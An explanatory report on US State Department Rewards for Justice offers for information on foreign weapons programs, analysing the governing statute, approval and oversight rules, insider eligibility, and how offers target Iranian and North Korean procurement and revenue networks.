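# State-funded rewards for information on foreign weapons programs

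## What governments pay for and why they advertise it

Some governments offer money for information on where another state's weapons work happens, who does it, which firms supply it, and what hidden income funds it. The best-known offers come from Rewards for Justice (RFJ), which the US State Department's Diplomatic Security Service has run since 1984. RFJ announces what it wants information on and the maximum reward, opens a channel for tips, and sometimes mentions possible relocation to another country.

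In November 2026 RFJ offered up to $20 million and "possible relocation" for information about Iran's nuclear program. US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, posted the text on X, and ETV Bharat reproduced it in *US Offers Rs 188 Crore Reward And 'Possible Relocation'* (2026). The State Department sought information about facilities, equipment and people, including scientists, "or the movement of any of the above". The following week Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked the United Nations and its nuclear watchdog, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to condemn the offer. He wrote that it risked "encouraging espionage activities" and the targeting of nuclear scientists, according to Mint's *Iran Asks UN to Condemn $20 Million US Bounty for Nuclear Info*. Washington had said that inspectors could no longer keep track of Iran's nuclear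 equipment. Both accounts can be true, which is a large part of why such offers are hard to judge.

### Four ways to pay for a secret

A reward offer is a public promise to pay for information that leads to a stated result. Governments also buy secrets in at least three other ways, and treating all these methods as the same leads to mistaken conclusions about reward offers. In the table, "insider" means a person whose work gives them access to non-public facts about a program.

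| Payment | Who receives it | What the government buys | How openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reward | Anyone with the information, often a stranger to the paying government | Information that leads to a result, such as an arrest or the disruption of a financial network | The offer is public; the recipient's name usually stays secret |
| Secret salary | A recruited agent: an insider who stays in the job and reports to an intelligence officer | A continuing supply of secrets | Secret throughout |
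| Resettlement | A defector: an insider who leaves the state that runs the program and cooperates with another | What the person knows, and the rival's loss of a skilled worker | The possibility may be public; the arrangements are secret |
| Regulator's award | A person who reports a company's breach of the law | Evidence for an enforcement case, paid for with a share of the penalty | The rules are public; the recipient may stay anonymous |

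An intelligence officer who offers an insider a secret salary has usually picked that person out and studied them for months before making an approach. A reward offer goes out to everybody, and the person with the information decides whether to come forward. A regulator pays its awards out of the fines it collects, so they work for information about a bank or an exporter it can punish, but not about a foreign weapons laboratory it cannot fine.

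Congress drew one of these boundaries in the U.S. Code's *Department of State rewards program*, which requires the Secretary of State to agree procedures with the Attorney General so that rewards do not "duplicate or interfere with the payment of informants" by the Justice Department. That clause covers people who help criminal investigators, but it does not settle how to classify someone who keeps supplying information after a first tip. An engineer who answers an advertisement, takes the money and agrees to send more information next month is effectively a recruited agent, and if the same engineer accepts relocation, a defector as well. A rival government can therefore learn little about the kind of source it is facing from what the payment is called.

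Governments advertise rewards because they often do not know who has the information they need, and an intelligence service cannot approach someone it has never heard of. Congress let the Secretary of State spend program money on radio, television and newspaper advertisements, and on surveys of media habits and literacy in countries associated with terrorism. In the program's earlier years, security officers at American embassies arranged for matchbooks with photographs of wanted men to reach local bars. The modern equivalent is a social media account in Korean or Mandarin. In its *Rewards for Justice Reward Offer for Information on Foreign Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021), the State Department announced a tips channel on Tor, a network that conceals who is communicating with whom, and said it might pay rewards in cryptocurrency.

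A drawback of advertising is that the rival state sees the advertisement too. Its counterintelligence officers, who try to find and stop people passing secrets to other states, learn which subject the paying government needs more information about and whom to watch.

### How Rewards for Justice grew

The program began with a much narrower purpose. The *1984 Act to Combat International Terrorism* (1984), which the U.S. Congress passed in October 1984, allowed the Secretary of State to pay for information on terrorist attacks against Americans or American property abroad. The information had to lead to an arrest or conviction, or help to prevent or resolve an attack. No reward could exceed $500,000, and the President or the Secretary had to personally approve any reward of $100,000 or more. The Attorney General could pay similar rewards for information on terrorism inside the United States,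 and could admit informants under either scheme, along with their families, to the federal witness protection program. Denny (2004), writing for an official U.S. news service, described the original aim as helping the government capture or kill terrorists who had killed Americans.

The size of the rewards and the subjects they covered then changed. Congress raised the ceiling to $2 million in 1989, $5 million in 1998 and $25 million in 2004, fifty times what it had been twenty years earlier, and allowed larger rewards in some terrorism cases.

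The change in the subject of rewards mattered more for weapons programs, and it began with terrorist financing. As part of the war on terrorism, the U.S. Treasury and State Departments announced a $5 million reward for information leading to the disruption of any terrorism-financing operation, and in 2004 Congress added the disruption of terrorist finances to the rewards statute. Disrupting a financial network may require only an account number and a cooperative bank, while an arrest requires a suspect whom police can reach. The new wording therefore let the program pay for results against people who would never be tried in an American court.

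For some years the program's targets remained terrorists. The State Department's *Rewards for Justice Program* page, archived in 2012, still described the work only in those terms. Amendments in 2013 added transnational organized crime and more war crimes cases. In August 2017 Congress added people who break into computers on a foreign government's orders and the finances of people who support the North Korean regime in specified ways. RFJ then launched an offer of up to $5 million for information on North Korea. Hotham reported in *U.S. offering million-dollar rewards for intel on North Korean sanctions-busting* that the offer covered the transfer of banned goods between ships at sea, North Koreans sent abroad to earn money for the state, weapons proliferation, and the foreign businesses involved in any of these.

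The reward offers for information on election interference closely track the statute. The first, described in HSToday's *Rewards for Justice Offers up to $10M for Information on Foreign Interference*, relied on the hacking provision, so it covered only interference that involved a computer crime. Congress listed election interference separately in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, which allowed a later offer, also carried by HSToday, to cover disinformation and bot farms.

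By December 2024 the program's website listed four subjects: terrorism, election interference, foreign-directed hacking and North Korean finance (quoted in Radio Free Asia, *US offers $5 million bounty for information on North Korean IT firms*, 2024). Iran became the priority during the war that the United States and Israel began against it in February 2026. In March RFJ offered up to $10 million for the whereabouts of the new Supreme Leader and nine other senior figures (CBS News, *U.S. offers $10 million reward, chance to relocate*). In May it offered up to $15 million for information on the finances of the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to the Supreme Leader (reproduced in Iran Watch, *Rewards for Justice*, 2026). The nuclear offer followed in November.

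### Why weapons programs attract offers

States that build weapons in breach of their promises hide the work, so outsiders often argue over what they can see. President Trump said in November 2026 that one or two Iranian sites still had to be dealt with, and he named Pickaxe Mountain in central Iran. Tehran strongly denies that it is a nuclear facility. Satellites can photograph the mountain, but the two governments disagree about how the tunnels and rooms inside it are used, which a person who has worked there would know.

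The people with the most useful information about a weapons program are usually the least able to answer a reward offer safely. Very few people have such information, which makes each of them valuable but also easy to find. If forty engineers knew a fact that has just reached a foreign government, the security service has only forty people to question. A scientist in a closed program may also live under travel limits and monitored communications, and has family within the state's reach.

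Suppliers, shippers and bankers abroad may also have useful information, even if they have never worked inside a weapons program. Most programs need parts and money from outside, and get them through a procurement network, meaning the firms, agents and banks through which restricted goods reach the program. North Korea, under heavy sanctions, also needs ways to earn foreign currency. The State Department's *Rewards for Justice* (2024) describes a reward offer concerning one scheme that involved many outsiders. Two firms, one in China and one in Russia, managed some 130 North Korean IT workers who took remote jobs with American employers under stolen, borrowed or purchased identities. The scheme brought in at least $88 million between 2017 and 2023. It needed Americans to buy or receive laptops, money transfer accounts to collect the wages, and bank accounts in China to hold them. Any of the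 people who handled those steps could have known something worth selling.

Other cases are similar. The Maritime Executive's *US Offers $5M Bounty on Singapore Shipowner for North Korean Trade* described the charge that Kwek Kee Seng hid his dealings behind shell companies. Cambodia had already seized the Courageous, a tanker from the scheme that, according to American evidence, had transferred more than $1.5 million of oil to a North Korean ship. The U.S. Treasury Department has accused a representative of a North Korean trading company of running a business out of Vietnam, and in that case the State Department offered up to $3 million through a separate program aimed at organized crime. Ships can be spotted even without an informant on board, because the "shadow fleet" described in VOA's *North Korea Ship-to-Ship Transfers* has to sail on open water. RFJ has taken the same approach to Iranian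 drones, offering up to $15 million for information that would disrupt the financial backing of the manufacturer Kimia Part Sivan, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *US Offers $15 Million Reward for Information Leading to IRGC Drone Network*.

The people a reward offer can reach hold the less important secrets, a trade-off that the advertised sums tend to obscure. A shipping agent can expose a payment or a cargo but will seldom know how far along a warhead is.

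The November 2026 offer targets the important ones, and it also differs from the older pattern in not requiring a particular result. RFJ's North Korean offers promise money for information "that leads to the disruption" of something. The published wording for Iran's nuclear program mentions only information about it, and the State Department gave no parameters for what would earn the full sum, as Deccan Chronicle noted in *US Offers $20 Million Reward for Info on Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2026). This makes the offer look more like intelligence collection than help for the police, and Araghchi's complaint is strongest on this point.

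### Verification, and what satellites miss

Washington's defense of the offer depends on the arms control concept of verification, the process by which parties to an agreement determine whether the others are keeping it. Verification seldom yields certainty, but a workable system is likely enough to detect cheating, and to detect it early enough, that a party does better by complying.

States have two established ways of learning about foreign weapons programs. The first is inspection by consent. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites, count material and check it against what the state has declared, under agreements known as safeguards. But a state can withdraw its consent. After American and Israeli strikes in June 2025, Iran restricted the inspectors' access, and they can no longer establish where its stockpile of highly enriched uranium is. The stockpile's location matters because Iran had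 enriched uranium to 60 percent purity, a short technical step from the 90 percent that a weapon requires.

The second way is for a state to use its own satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call national technical means and which can be used without the other state's consent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each side to monitor the other by such means and forbade interference with them. They work well for large outdoor objects, such as missile silos, but poorly for a centrifuge hall under a mountain. An agreement to limit AI development would face the same problem because a satellite can find a data center but cannot reveal what the chips inside are training.

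A human source can fill that gap, perhaps by telling inspectors which door to open. But a tip bought by one government is not yet verification, because the other parties cannot question the source and may suspect the buyer of choosing which tips to disclose. They have good reason to suspect this when the buyer is at war with the state in question. This is the practical difference between a national bounty, which one state offers on its own authority to people inside a rival's program, and a neutral reward, which a treaty body answerable to all the parties would pay for reports of a breach by any of them.

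### What to ask of any offer

Six questions separate a sound offer from a reckless one. They do not carry equal weight in every case.

1. Has the paying state's own law authorized it? RFJ can pay only for the kinds of result that Congress has listed. For Iran the answer may turn on a definition of terrorism that takes in substantial help to a non-nuclear-weapon state in acquiring a nuclear explosive.
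2. Whom can it reach? An advertisement that only closely watched scientists could usefully answer may produce silence, or arrests.
3. Can anyone test the tip? Twenty million dollars will attract inventive people as well as informed ones, and a claim about a site that inspectors cannot enter is difficult to check.
4. Whom does it endanger? The informant and the informant's family come first, but the people whom the tip describes may be at risk as well. Assassins killed at least four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, and another, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in 2020. An offer that pays for the movements of scientists has to answer for that history, whatever its sponsors intend.
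5. How will the rival respond? It may tighten security, punish the innocent, shut out inspectors or advertise rewards of its own.
6. Is it lawful outside the paying state? An act of Congress settles the matter for American officials. It does not bind Iran, where the informant may face trial, and it does not decide whether one state may openly pay another's citizens to break their own country's secrecy laws.

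## Checking that the law allows the offer

The Secretary of State may pay rewards only for information that leads to one of the fifteen results listed in section 2708 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, so an American official drafting an offer has to find a paragraph in that list that covers it. No paragraph covers foreign weapons programs as such. Congress built the list piecemeal, so the table below rearranges it by what has to happen before the Secretary can pay.

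| What the information must lead to | Whom or what it concerns | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest or conviction | Terrorism against Americans or American property, including plots and attempts | 1, 2 |
| Arrest or conviction | Major drug trafficking, and attacks on American drug enforcement staff or their families | 3 |
| Arrest or conviction | Helping someone commit most of the listed crimes | 4 |
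| Arrest or conviction | Transnational organized crime, including plots and attempts | 8, 9 |
| Arrest, conviction or transfer to a tribunal | War crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide | 10 |
| Prevention, frustration or favorable resolution | The terrorism, drug, organized crime and war crimes cases above, and election interference | 5 |
| Identification or location | Key leaders of terrorist organizations and crime groups | 6 |
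| Identification or location | People who help to break into computers for a foreign government | 11 |
| Identification or location | Foreigners who interfere in American elections | 13 |
| Disruption of financial mechanisms | Foreign terrorist organizations and crime groups | 7 |
| Disruption of financial mechanisms | People who have engaged in listed dealings with North Korea | 12 |
| Rescue, prevention, arrest and similar results | The taking of American hostages | 14 |
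| Seizure or return of assets | Money stolen through foreign government corruption | 15 |

Congress attached these conditions to the payment and left the wording of advertisements largely to the State Department, so RFJ can offer up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program without naming a result. Before paying, however, the Secretary must connect the tip to a result listed in the law. If a technician sent accurate floor plans of a tunnel complex and nothing came of them, there would be no basis for a reward, even though the advertisement asked for exactly that information. The Secretary can also refuse to pay for a tip that does lead to a listed result, because Congress left payment to the Secretary's "sole discretion".

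### Who approves a reward and who can challenge it

The Secretary must approve any reward above $100,000 and cannot delegate that decision. The Attorney General must also agree before any payment "in a matter over which there is Federal criminal jurisdiction". In other matters the Secretary consults the relevant departments "as appropriate". The Justice Department can therefore block payment for a tip about a launderer who moved money through New York, but it is at most consulted about a tip on a foreign laboratory that has broken no American law, even though an offer aimed at such a laboratory is the most likely to look like espionage.

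The maximum reward is $25 million, with two exceptions. The Secretary may personally authorize any larger sum that he determines is necessary to combat terrorism or defend the country against terrorist acts. He may also offer up to $50 million, without that determination, for the capture of the leader of a foreign terrorist organization. Neither exception mentions weapons, so an offer above $25 million for information on a weapons program would have to qualify as counterterrorism. Until 2001, Congress could not appropriate money that would take the program's unspent funds above $15 million, so the program could not have paid a $20 million reward from those funds.

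Congress mostly learns about rewards afterwards. After authorizing a reward, the Secretary must tell the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees whom it concerns, how much it is, what acts prompted it and how the department is publicizing it. Read literally, the section requires him to wait at least 15 days before sending this report and sets no deadline. Within 30 days of paying a reward, he must send another report that names the recipient and discusses how much the information mattered. Both reports may be classified. An annual report gives total spending, including advertising. The committees get advance notice only of payments that include cryptocurrency and of public rewards for particular foreigners accused of war crimes or similar offenses, and they cannot veto either.

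Courts have almost no role. Congress made the Secretary's determinations "final and conclusive" and exempted them from judicial review, so an informant who receives nothing cannot sue for the advertised reward. The exemption covers only determinations made under the section, so a court might still hear a claim that the Secretary had acted wholly outside it. But few people could show that they had been personally harmed, as American courts require before hearing a case. If the department's lawyers read the law carelessly, their reading would probably stand unless the two committees objected.

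### When nuclear work counts as terrorism

The broadest legal route to weapons-related rewards depends on the definition of an "act of international terrorism". In 1994 Congress provided that the term includes "any act substantially contributing to the acquisition of" a nuclear explosive device or unsafeguarded special nuclear material by an individual, a group or a non-nuclear-weapon state. Such material is, broadly, plutonium or enriched uranium held outside IAEA safeguards or in breach of them.

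Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a non-nuclear-weapon state is any country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Iran qualifies, and so does North Korea, despite its arsenal. Russia and China do not, so this route does not cover their own nuclear weapons programs. It also does not cover missiles or chemical and biological weapons.

The results themselves pose a harder problem. Paragraphs 1 and 2 concern terrorism "against a United States person or United States property", and paragraph 5 uses the same description. An engineer who installs a centrifuge in central Iran has not acted against a United States person or property in the ordinary sense of those words.

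Congress evidently thought the definition and the condition were compatible. The condition was already in the law when Congress added the definition in 1994. In the same act, Congress removed a separate requirement, that the terrorism take place mainly abroad, from the sentence containing the condition, but left the condition alone. It kept both the definition and the condition when it rewrote the whole section in *Public Law 105-323* (1998). A government lawyer can argue from this history that Congress regarded a bomb in the wrong hands as inherently a threat to Americans, because otherwise the definition would add almost nothing.

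Two points weaken that argument. Even with the condition applied in full, the definition would let the Secretary reward the arrest of someone selling uranium to a group that meant to bomb an American city, before anyone had planned the attack. Congress also showed that it could leave the condition out when it let the program publicize other governments' rewards for terrorism that does not involve Americans, but it did not extend the Secretary's own power to pay to those cases.

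The Secretary would be safer making a written finding that the weapon would threaten American people or property. He could support that finding fairly easily for Iran after the war that began in February 2026. It would be much harder to support for a friendly state, although the definition of terrorism would cover that state's program too.

The tip must also produce a result. For a nuclear program, the most likely result is the "frustration" of an act under paragraph 5. Information that let inspectors secure undeclared uranium would qualify, and based on the wording alone, information that guided an airstrike would too. A report that only confirmed what American analysts already believed probably wouldn't qualify.

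The US Code's *Atomic Weapons and Special Nuclear Materials Information Rewards*, which dates from 1955, offers rewards for information about atomic weapons and nuclear material that people illegally bring into, make in or export from the United States. It does not cover a tip about a bomb that Iran builds at home. Unlike section 2708, it allows three senior officials acting together to admit a foreign informant and the informant's immediate family for permanent residence. Section 2708 allows the Secretary to take protective measures in connection with a payment but does not mention visas, so an RFJ offer of relocation has to draw on other immigration powers.

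### A misprint in the North Korean paragraph

Paragraph 12 allows rewards for disrupting the finances of anyone who has engaged in certain conduct involving North Korea. The conduct need not harm an American or amount to terrorism. The printed text cites section 2914 of title 22 for the list of this conduct, but the list is in section 9214.

The wrong number is a mistake dating from 2017. In the official compilation of the US Congress's *Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act* (2022), section 323 refers to conduct described in section 104 of the North Korea Sanctions and Policy Enhancement Act of 2016, followed by the incorrect citation "22 U.S.C. 2914" in brackets. Section 332 of the same law correctly cites section 104 as 9214. Congress made small corrections to paragraph 12 in 2021 but did not fix the transposed digits.

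The mistake should have no legal effect. Congress has never enacted title 22 of the Code as law in its own right, so the text of the original act controls, and it refers to section 104. An official should cite the 2016 act by name to avoid the question.

The list in the US Code's *Designation of persons* covers financial transactions related to weapons and trade in restricted technology. It also covers selling luxury goods to North Korea, helping the government censor its people and buying North Korean fishing rights. Congress wanted to cut off the state's income generally, so an official does not have to prove that a particular payment funded a missile.

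Paragraph 12 covers only subsections (a) and (b)(1) of the list, not the offenses Congress added in subsection (g) in 2019. Selling North Korea a significant number of ships, for example, falls under subsection (g), so paragraph 12 does not cover that sale unless the seller has also done something listed in (a) or (b)(1). Paragraph 12 also authorizes rewards only for disrupting finances. A reward for a tip about where North Korea keeps its warheads would have to qualify under the nuclear definition, despite that definition's difficulties.

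### Officials who break ranks

Most people with direct knowledge of a weapons program work for the state that runs it, so a ban on rewards for foreign officials would make many offers ineffective. Section 2708 appears to contain such a ban, since it denies a reward to a foreign official who supplies information "while in the performance of his or her official duties." Congress has used this wording since at least 1998.

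The clause excludes only officials who supply information as part of their official duties. How they learned it makes no difference. A police officer in an allied country who passes a file to the FBI as part of his job is ineligible, which makes sense because allied police might otherwise hold files back until someone offered to pay. The clause does not exclude a nuclear engineer who secretly writes to RFJ, even if he learned everything he knows at work, because he is breaching his duties by writing.

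Under the better reading of the phrase, an insider could still be eligible if he reports in secret and stays in the job, has resigned, or has fled. Reading it as a reference to time would make an official ineligible if he sent the message during working hours. That would be odd, because an engineer who used his office computer at noon would lose a reward he could have earned from home that evening.

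The law does exclude a fourth case, in which a rival's counterintelligence service orders an officer to pose as a volunteer and feed the Americans false or harmless material. That officer is performing his official duties when he supplies it, so the Secretary could refuse to pay him, but only if someone discovered that he was acting under orders.

### Two other sources of reward money

The Defense Department has a separate power under section 127b of title 10, which suits commanders in the field. It may pay up to $5 million for information or nonlethal help that benefits American military operations abroad against international terrorism or helps protect American forces. The payment does not depend on an arrest or a disrupted bank account. But the help must serve one of those two purposes, so the power fits a tip about a planned drone attack on a base much better than one about a uranium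 plant.

The State Department runs its Transnational Organized Crime Rewards Program through a different bureau from RFJ, but both programs have the same legal basis, section 2708. The organized crime program relies mainly on additions that Congress made to that section in 2013, which cover more than the program's name suggests. "Transnational organized crime" includes any offense that involves a foreign jurisdiction, aims at a financial or other material benefit, and carries a possible sentence of at least four years under American law. Willful breaches of American sanctions and export controls carry sentences of up to twenty years. A smuggler who ships restricted machine tools for profit can therefore meet the definition without belonging to a criminal organization.

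Supporters of a bill to expand the rewards have claimed, as the law firm Barnes Richardson wrote, that the existing programs offered nothing for reports of sanctions evasion. This is overstated, given paragraph 12 and the broad definition of organized crime. But the programs do leave a gap, because outside the North Korean cases, a report of sanctions evasion generally has to lead to an arrest, a conviction, the prevention of the crime or the disruption of a group's finances, and identifying an ordinary evader is not enough.

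The House tried to close the gap in November 2020 by passing *H.R. 4802* (US Congress, 2020). The bill would have provided rewards for identifying or locating anyone who knowingly traded in export-controlled goods, services or technology in breach of American or United Nations sanctions, or who gave such trade financial or technical help. It died in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The House took up a successor, H.R. 1036, in July 2021, according to the Congressional Record's *Bassam Barabandi Rewards for Justice Act* (2021), and a Senate committee reported an amended version a year later. Section 2708 still contains no such paragraph.

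### Three insiders willing to talk

Suppose three people each offer to tell the United States about their work. One is a North Korean banker posted to China, another sells drone parts to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the third is an engineer in a rival state's lawful AI program.

**The banker** is the easiest case. He keeps accounts through which his government launders money, and he knows which Chinese banks hold correspondent accounts for his own bank, which let it make payments through them. Both activities are on the US Code list. So is helping to run a foreign branch of a North Korean bank, but only for conduct since August 2017. If his account numbers enable a bank to freeze the money, the Secretary can pay him under paragraph 12 even if nobody is arrested. His employer belongs to the North Korean state, but he is acting against its orders, so the bar on officials should not apply.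 The Attorney General would probably have to agree to the payment, because American criminal law applies to many of these transactions.

The offer to **the supplier** depends on paragraph 7, which allows rewards for disrupting the finances of a foreign terrorist organization. The State Department put the Guards on its list of such organizations in 2019. An invoice that exposes the account the Guards use to buy engines could therefore earn a reward if the payments then stop. The supplier's part in the trade does not disqualify him, because Congress excluded only officials acting in the course of duty. However, a reward does not give him immunity from prosecution.

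He would earn nothing under paragraph 7 for knowing how the drones work. If he can provide evidence that leads to the arrest of other smugglers, paragraph 8 may cover it as organized crime. Evidence against someone who helped carry out a drone attack on Americans could qualify under paragraph 4. If the Guards came off the terrorism list, paragraph 7 would apply only if the State Department could treat them as a crime group.

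**The engineer** has information that no paragraph of the law covers. She can describe what her laboratory is training, how much computing power it uses and which safety tests it skipped, but none of this is terrorism, organized crime or election interference, and the nuclear definition does not cover software. If colleagues broke into an American company's computers on their government's orders, paragraph 11 would allow a reward for identifying them. If a middleman smuggled restricted chips to the laboratory for profit, paragraph 8 might allow a reward for evidence that led to his arrest. Both rewards would be for information about crimes around the program. The Secretary has no authority to pay her for an account of the program itself, whether or not a court would ever review the decision.

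### What Congress would have to add

The 2021 amendment, which let RFJ reward tips on election interference that involved no hacking, is a useful model. Congress added election interference to the program's stated purposes, wrote a new paragraph 13, extended paragraph 5 to cover preventing the interference, and defined the term. An AI amendment would need at least a new purpose, a new paragraph and a definition.

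The definition would be the difficult part, because each existing paragraph covers something Congress treats as wrong, whether a crime, a ground for sanctions or a covert attempt to sway an election, and a lawful AI program involves no such wrong. The wording of H.R. 4802 would not solve this problem, because it covers traders who break sanctions to deliver the chips but not ordinary research done with them.

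Congress could authorize rewards for any information on a rival's advanced AI work, which would turn a program that rewards reports of misconduct into one that openly pays for another country's secrets. Or it could wait for an international agreement and reward information that identifies a facility where a foreign government trains an AI system in breach of it. For this narrower version, Congress would still need to define the training that the agreement restricts, probably by the amount of computing power, and decide who determines that a breach has occurred. If Congress left that to the Secretary under the present section, his finding would be final.

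The $25 million ceiling would apply unless the Secretary could connect the case with terrorism. The bar on officials would not cover an engineer at a private company, but Congress might want to state that an engineer at a state laboratory can qualify too. It could also copy the residence provision from the 1955 law. Congress would have to decide whether to keep paying only for results. Under a paragraph that rewards finding breaches, an engineer who truthfully reported that her laboratory was keeping the agreement would earn nothing, even though the other parties would badly want to know that.

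## Aiming an offer at procurement and revenue networks

The Secretary of State can pay rewards for information that helps disrupt North Korea's finances, even without an arrest, but the State Department still has to decide which of the many people who handle the money to target with its advertisements. A useful informant must know something specific, such as an account number or the name of a ship, and be able to pass it on without a minder reading the message. Few North Koreans can communicate that privately, but many of the foreigners they do business with can, and they also know details of this kind.

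### Who sees the money on its way

North Korea sends laborers abroad and keeps most of what they earn. They brought in between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). The team consists of 11 governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, and began work after Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that used to monitor the sanctions. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work in at least 17 countries, mostly China and Russia, although the Security Council required every country to send such workers home by 2019. Some build military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan, and the Russian government disguises others as students.

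A North Korean laborer in Russia earns an average of about $7,500 a year. If his government takes 80 to 90 percent, as the team estimates, he keeps $750 to $1,500, and a $5 million reward would equal more than 3,000 years of his take-home pay. But the reward doesn't remove what keeps him quiet. North Korean officials restrict workers' contact with outsiders, and those who defect risk reprisals against their relatives, according to The Korea Times' *Up to 100,000 NK workers sent abroad* (2026). The labor broker, the foreman who signs the timesheets and the registrar of a college whose students never come to class are freer to talk, and the broker may know which account receives the wages.

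Remote IT work pays far better. American officials estimate that it earned North Korea nearly $800 million in 2024, according to CBS News' *U.S. imposes sanctions over North Korean scheme to use remote workers*. The programmer uses a stolen identity to get hired. To do the job from China or Russia, he also needs a paid host at an American address, who keeps the employer's laptop switched on and attaches a device that lets the programmer control it remotely. The salary goes to a shell company, which sends much of it overseas.

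Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two men from New Jersey, helped run a fraudulent remote IT worker scheme from about 2021 until October 2024. The conspirators used at least 80 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 100 companies and earned North Korea over $5 million, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. One conspirator overseas also took export-controlled data from a California defense contractor. A judge sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months.

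The Wangs and four other American hosts received a total of nearly $700,000, or less than $120,000 each on average. RFJ's maximum reward for information on North Korean finances is more than forty times that average, so a host who only wanted money would do better to report the scheme. But reporting it would mean confessing to a crime, and a reward does not include immunity.

People who have helped unknowingly are in a safer position. In *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026), Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, says a growing number of staffing agencies unwittingly vouch for North Korean tech workers. Some foreign freelancers share their clients' projects with North Korean programmers and split the fee. Some of the evidence is also easy to notice. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman whose scheme reached 309 companies,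 used more than 90 laptops in her home, according to *U.S. Posts $15M Reward in North Korea Counterfeit Tobacco Scheme* (Kim).

North Korea sells coal and buys oil by transferring cargo between ships at sea. Crews switch off their tracking signals, falsify papers and rename the ships. According to VOA, a North Korean ship stopped transmitting in the East China Sea in October 2025 and appeared to take oil from a tanker, the Hui Xin, which made another transfer at night in late December. Someone had evidently seen these meetings, so a reward adds little if it only produces another sighting. The tanker's manager, its insurer or the trader who sold the oil could supply the invoice, which shows who paid and through which bank.

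The tobacco business depended on American banks. Shell companies bought raw tobacco for North Korea, whose factories used it to make counterfeit cigarettes under brands such as Marlboro. Citibank, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo unknowingly processed at least 310 transactions worth about $74 million in one scheme, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Wanted by the FBI for $7 million*. The article drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. A leaf dealer or freight forwarder would have known where the tobacco was going, but the banks did not.

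Cryptocurrency theft brings in the most money and has the fewest outside witnesses at the start. North Korean hackers stole more than $3 billion in three years, mainly in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds*, published in late 2025. The exchange Bybit is suing over a single theft of about $1.5 billion in February 2025, according to VOA's *US Lawsuits Against North Korea Expand Beyond Detentions to Overseas Activities*. Anyone can watch stolen coins move on a public ledger, but the ledger doesn't show who owns each wallet. Outsiders become useful as informants when the thieves try to convert the coins to cash.

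At that point the same people often handle the different kinds of income. American investigators say that Sim Hyon-sop, a representative of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank, received cryptocurrency from both hackers and IT workers. He and his associates moved it through a series of wallets and sent it to brokers in the United Arab Emirates or China. The brokers exchanged it for cash, which they deposited in shell companies' accounts. Sim used these accounts to buy tobacco, communications equipment and helicopters. Ryu Hyun-woo, a North Korean diplomat in Kuwait who defected in 2019, said Sim had described his methods to him.

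The broker is probably the best person for an offer to reach. He knows which wallet the money leaves and which bank account it enters, he works for a commission, and he often isn't North Korean. According to The Insider's *U.S. sanctions two Russian nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency*, the Treasury has accused one Russian, Vitold Obertas, of converting about $2 million in cryptocurrency for a North Korean company and another, Ilya Boykov, of helping with about $3.5 million. The Treasury has also accused a Vietnamese businessman of converting about $2.5 million. Any clerk working for these men could have copied the records.

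A tip about income can also expose purchases for the weapons themselves. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Clandestine IT Worker Network Funding the DPRK's Weapons Programs*, Korea Sobaeksu Trading Company acted for the department that oversees North Korea's nuclear program, sending IT workers to Vietnam and taking part in nuclear procurement. The company that Obertas allegedly served also sends out IT workers and buys military technology. Someone who knows only how such a firm pays its programmers may therefore have the number of the account it uses to buy parts.

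Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border, also recurs in these cases. Kejia Wang went there to discuss the laptop scheme. The Treasury thinks Sim went there after the Emirates expelled him, and it has sanctioned a North Korean IT company that runs a team of workers in the city. Advertising in Mandarin to Dandong's freight agents and money changers would make more sense than appealing to North Koreans in general, though Chinese security officers can also work out that these people are the likely audience.

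### The offers since 2017

Most of the offers on North Korea repeat one that RFJ first advertised after the law changed in 2017, which promised $5 million for information that helps disrupt the North Korean government's finances. Later versions add new names and schemes. In November 2026 the State Department told Voice of America that it had been offering the money for almost ten years, according to 조's *미 국무부, 북한 해외 노동자 정보 제보 요청…최대 500만 달러 포상금*. Asked whether anything new had prompted that month's appeal about overseas workers, a spokesperson cited only the U.S. government's continuing interest.

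A second series of offers concerns hackers. An American advisory in April 2020 invited tips on North Korean hacking, including past operations, under the $5 million offer, according to Security Affairs' *U.S. offers up to $5 Million rewards for info*. In July 2022 RFJ doubled the maximum to $10 million for information on hackers who attack critical American systems such as hospitals, according to Dark Reading's *US Offers $10M Double-Reward for North Korea Cyberattacker Info* (2022). Infosecurity Magazine suggested the increase might mean that the $5 million version, published in March 2022, had produced nothing. Two years later the department offered up to $10 million for information on a single hacker, Rim Jong Hyok.

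In April 2023, the State Department offered up to $5 million through its organized crime program for Sim's arrest or conviction, VOA reported. In July 2025 it raised that to $7 million and added rewards for six alleged co-conspirators in the tobacco business, according to the department's *United States Disrupts North Korea Revenue Generation* (2025). It offered up to $3 million each for Kim Se Un and Myong Chol Min, and up to $500,000 each for Ri Won Ho, Ri Tong Min, Kim Yong Bok and Kim Chol Min. The advertised $15 million is the combined maximum for all seven men.

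The table also includes a November 2022 appeal reported in *US Offers Up to $5 Million to Curb North Korea's Illicit Activities* (Ching, 2022) and a May 2024 appeal announced by the U.S. State Department (2024).

| Date | Maximum | Subject | What the information must lead to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
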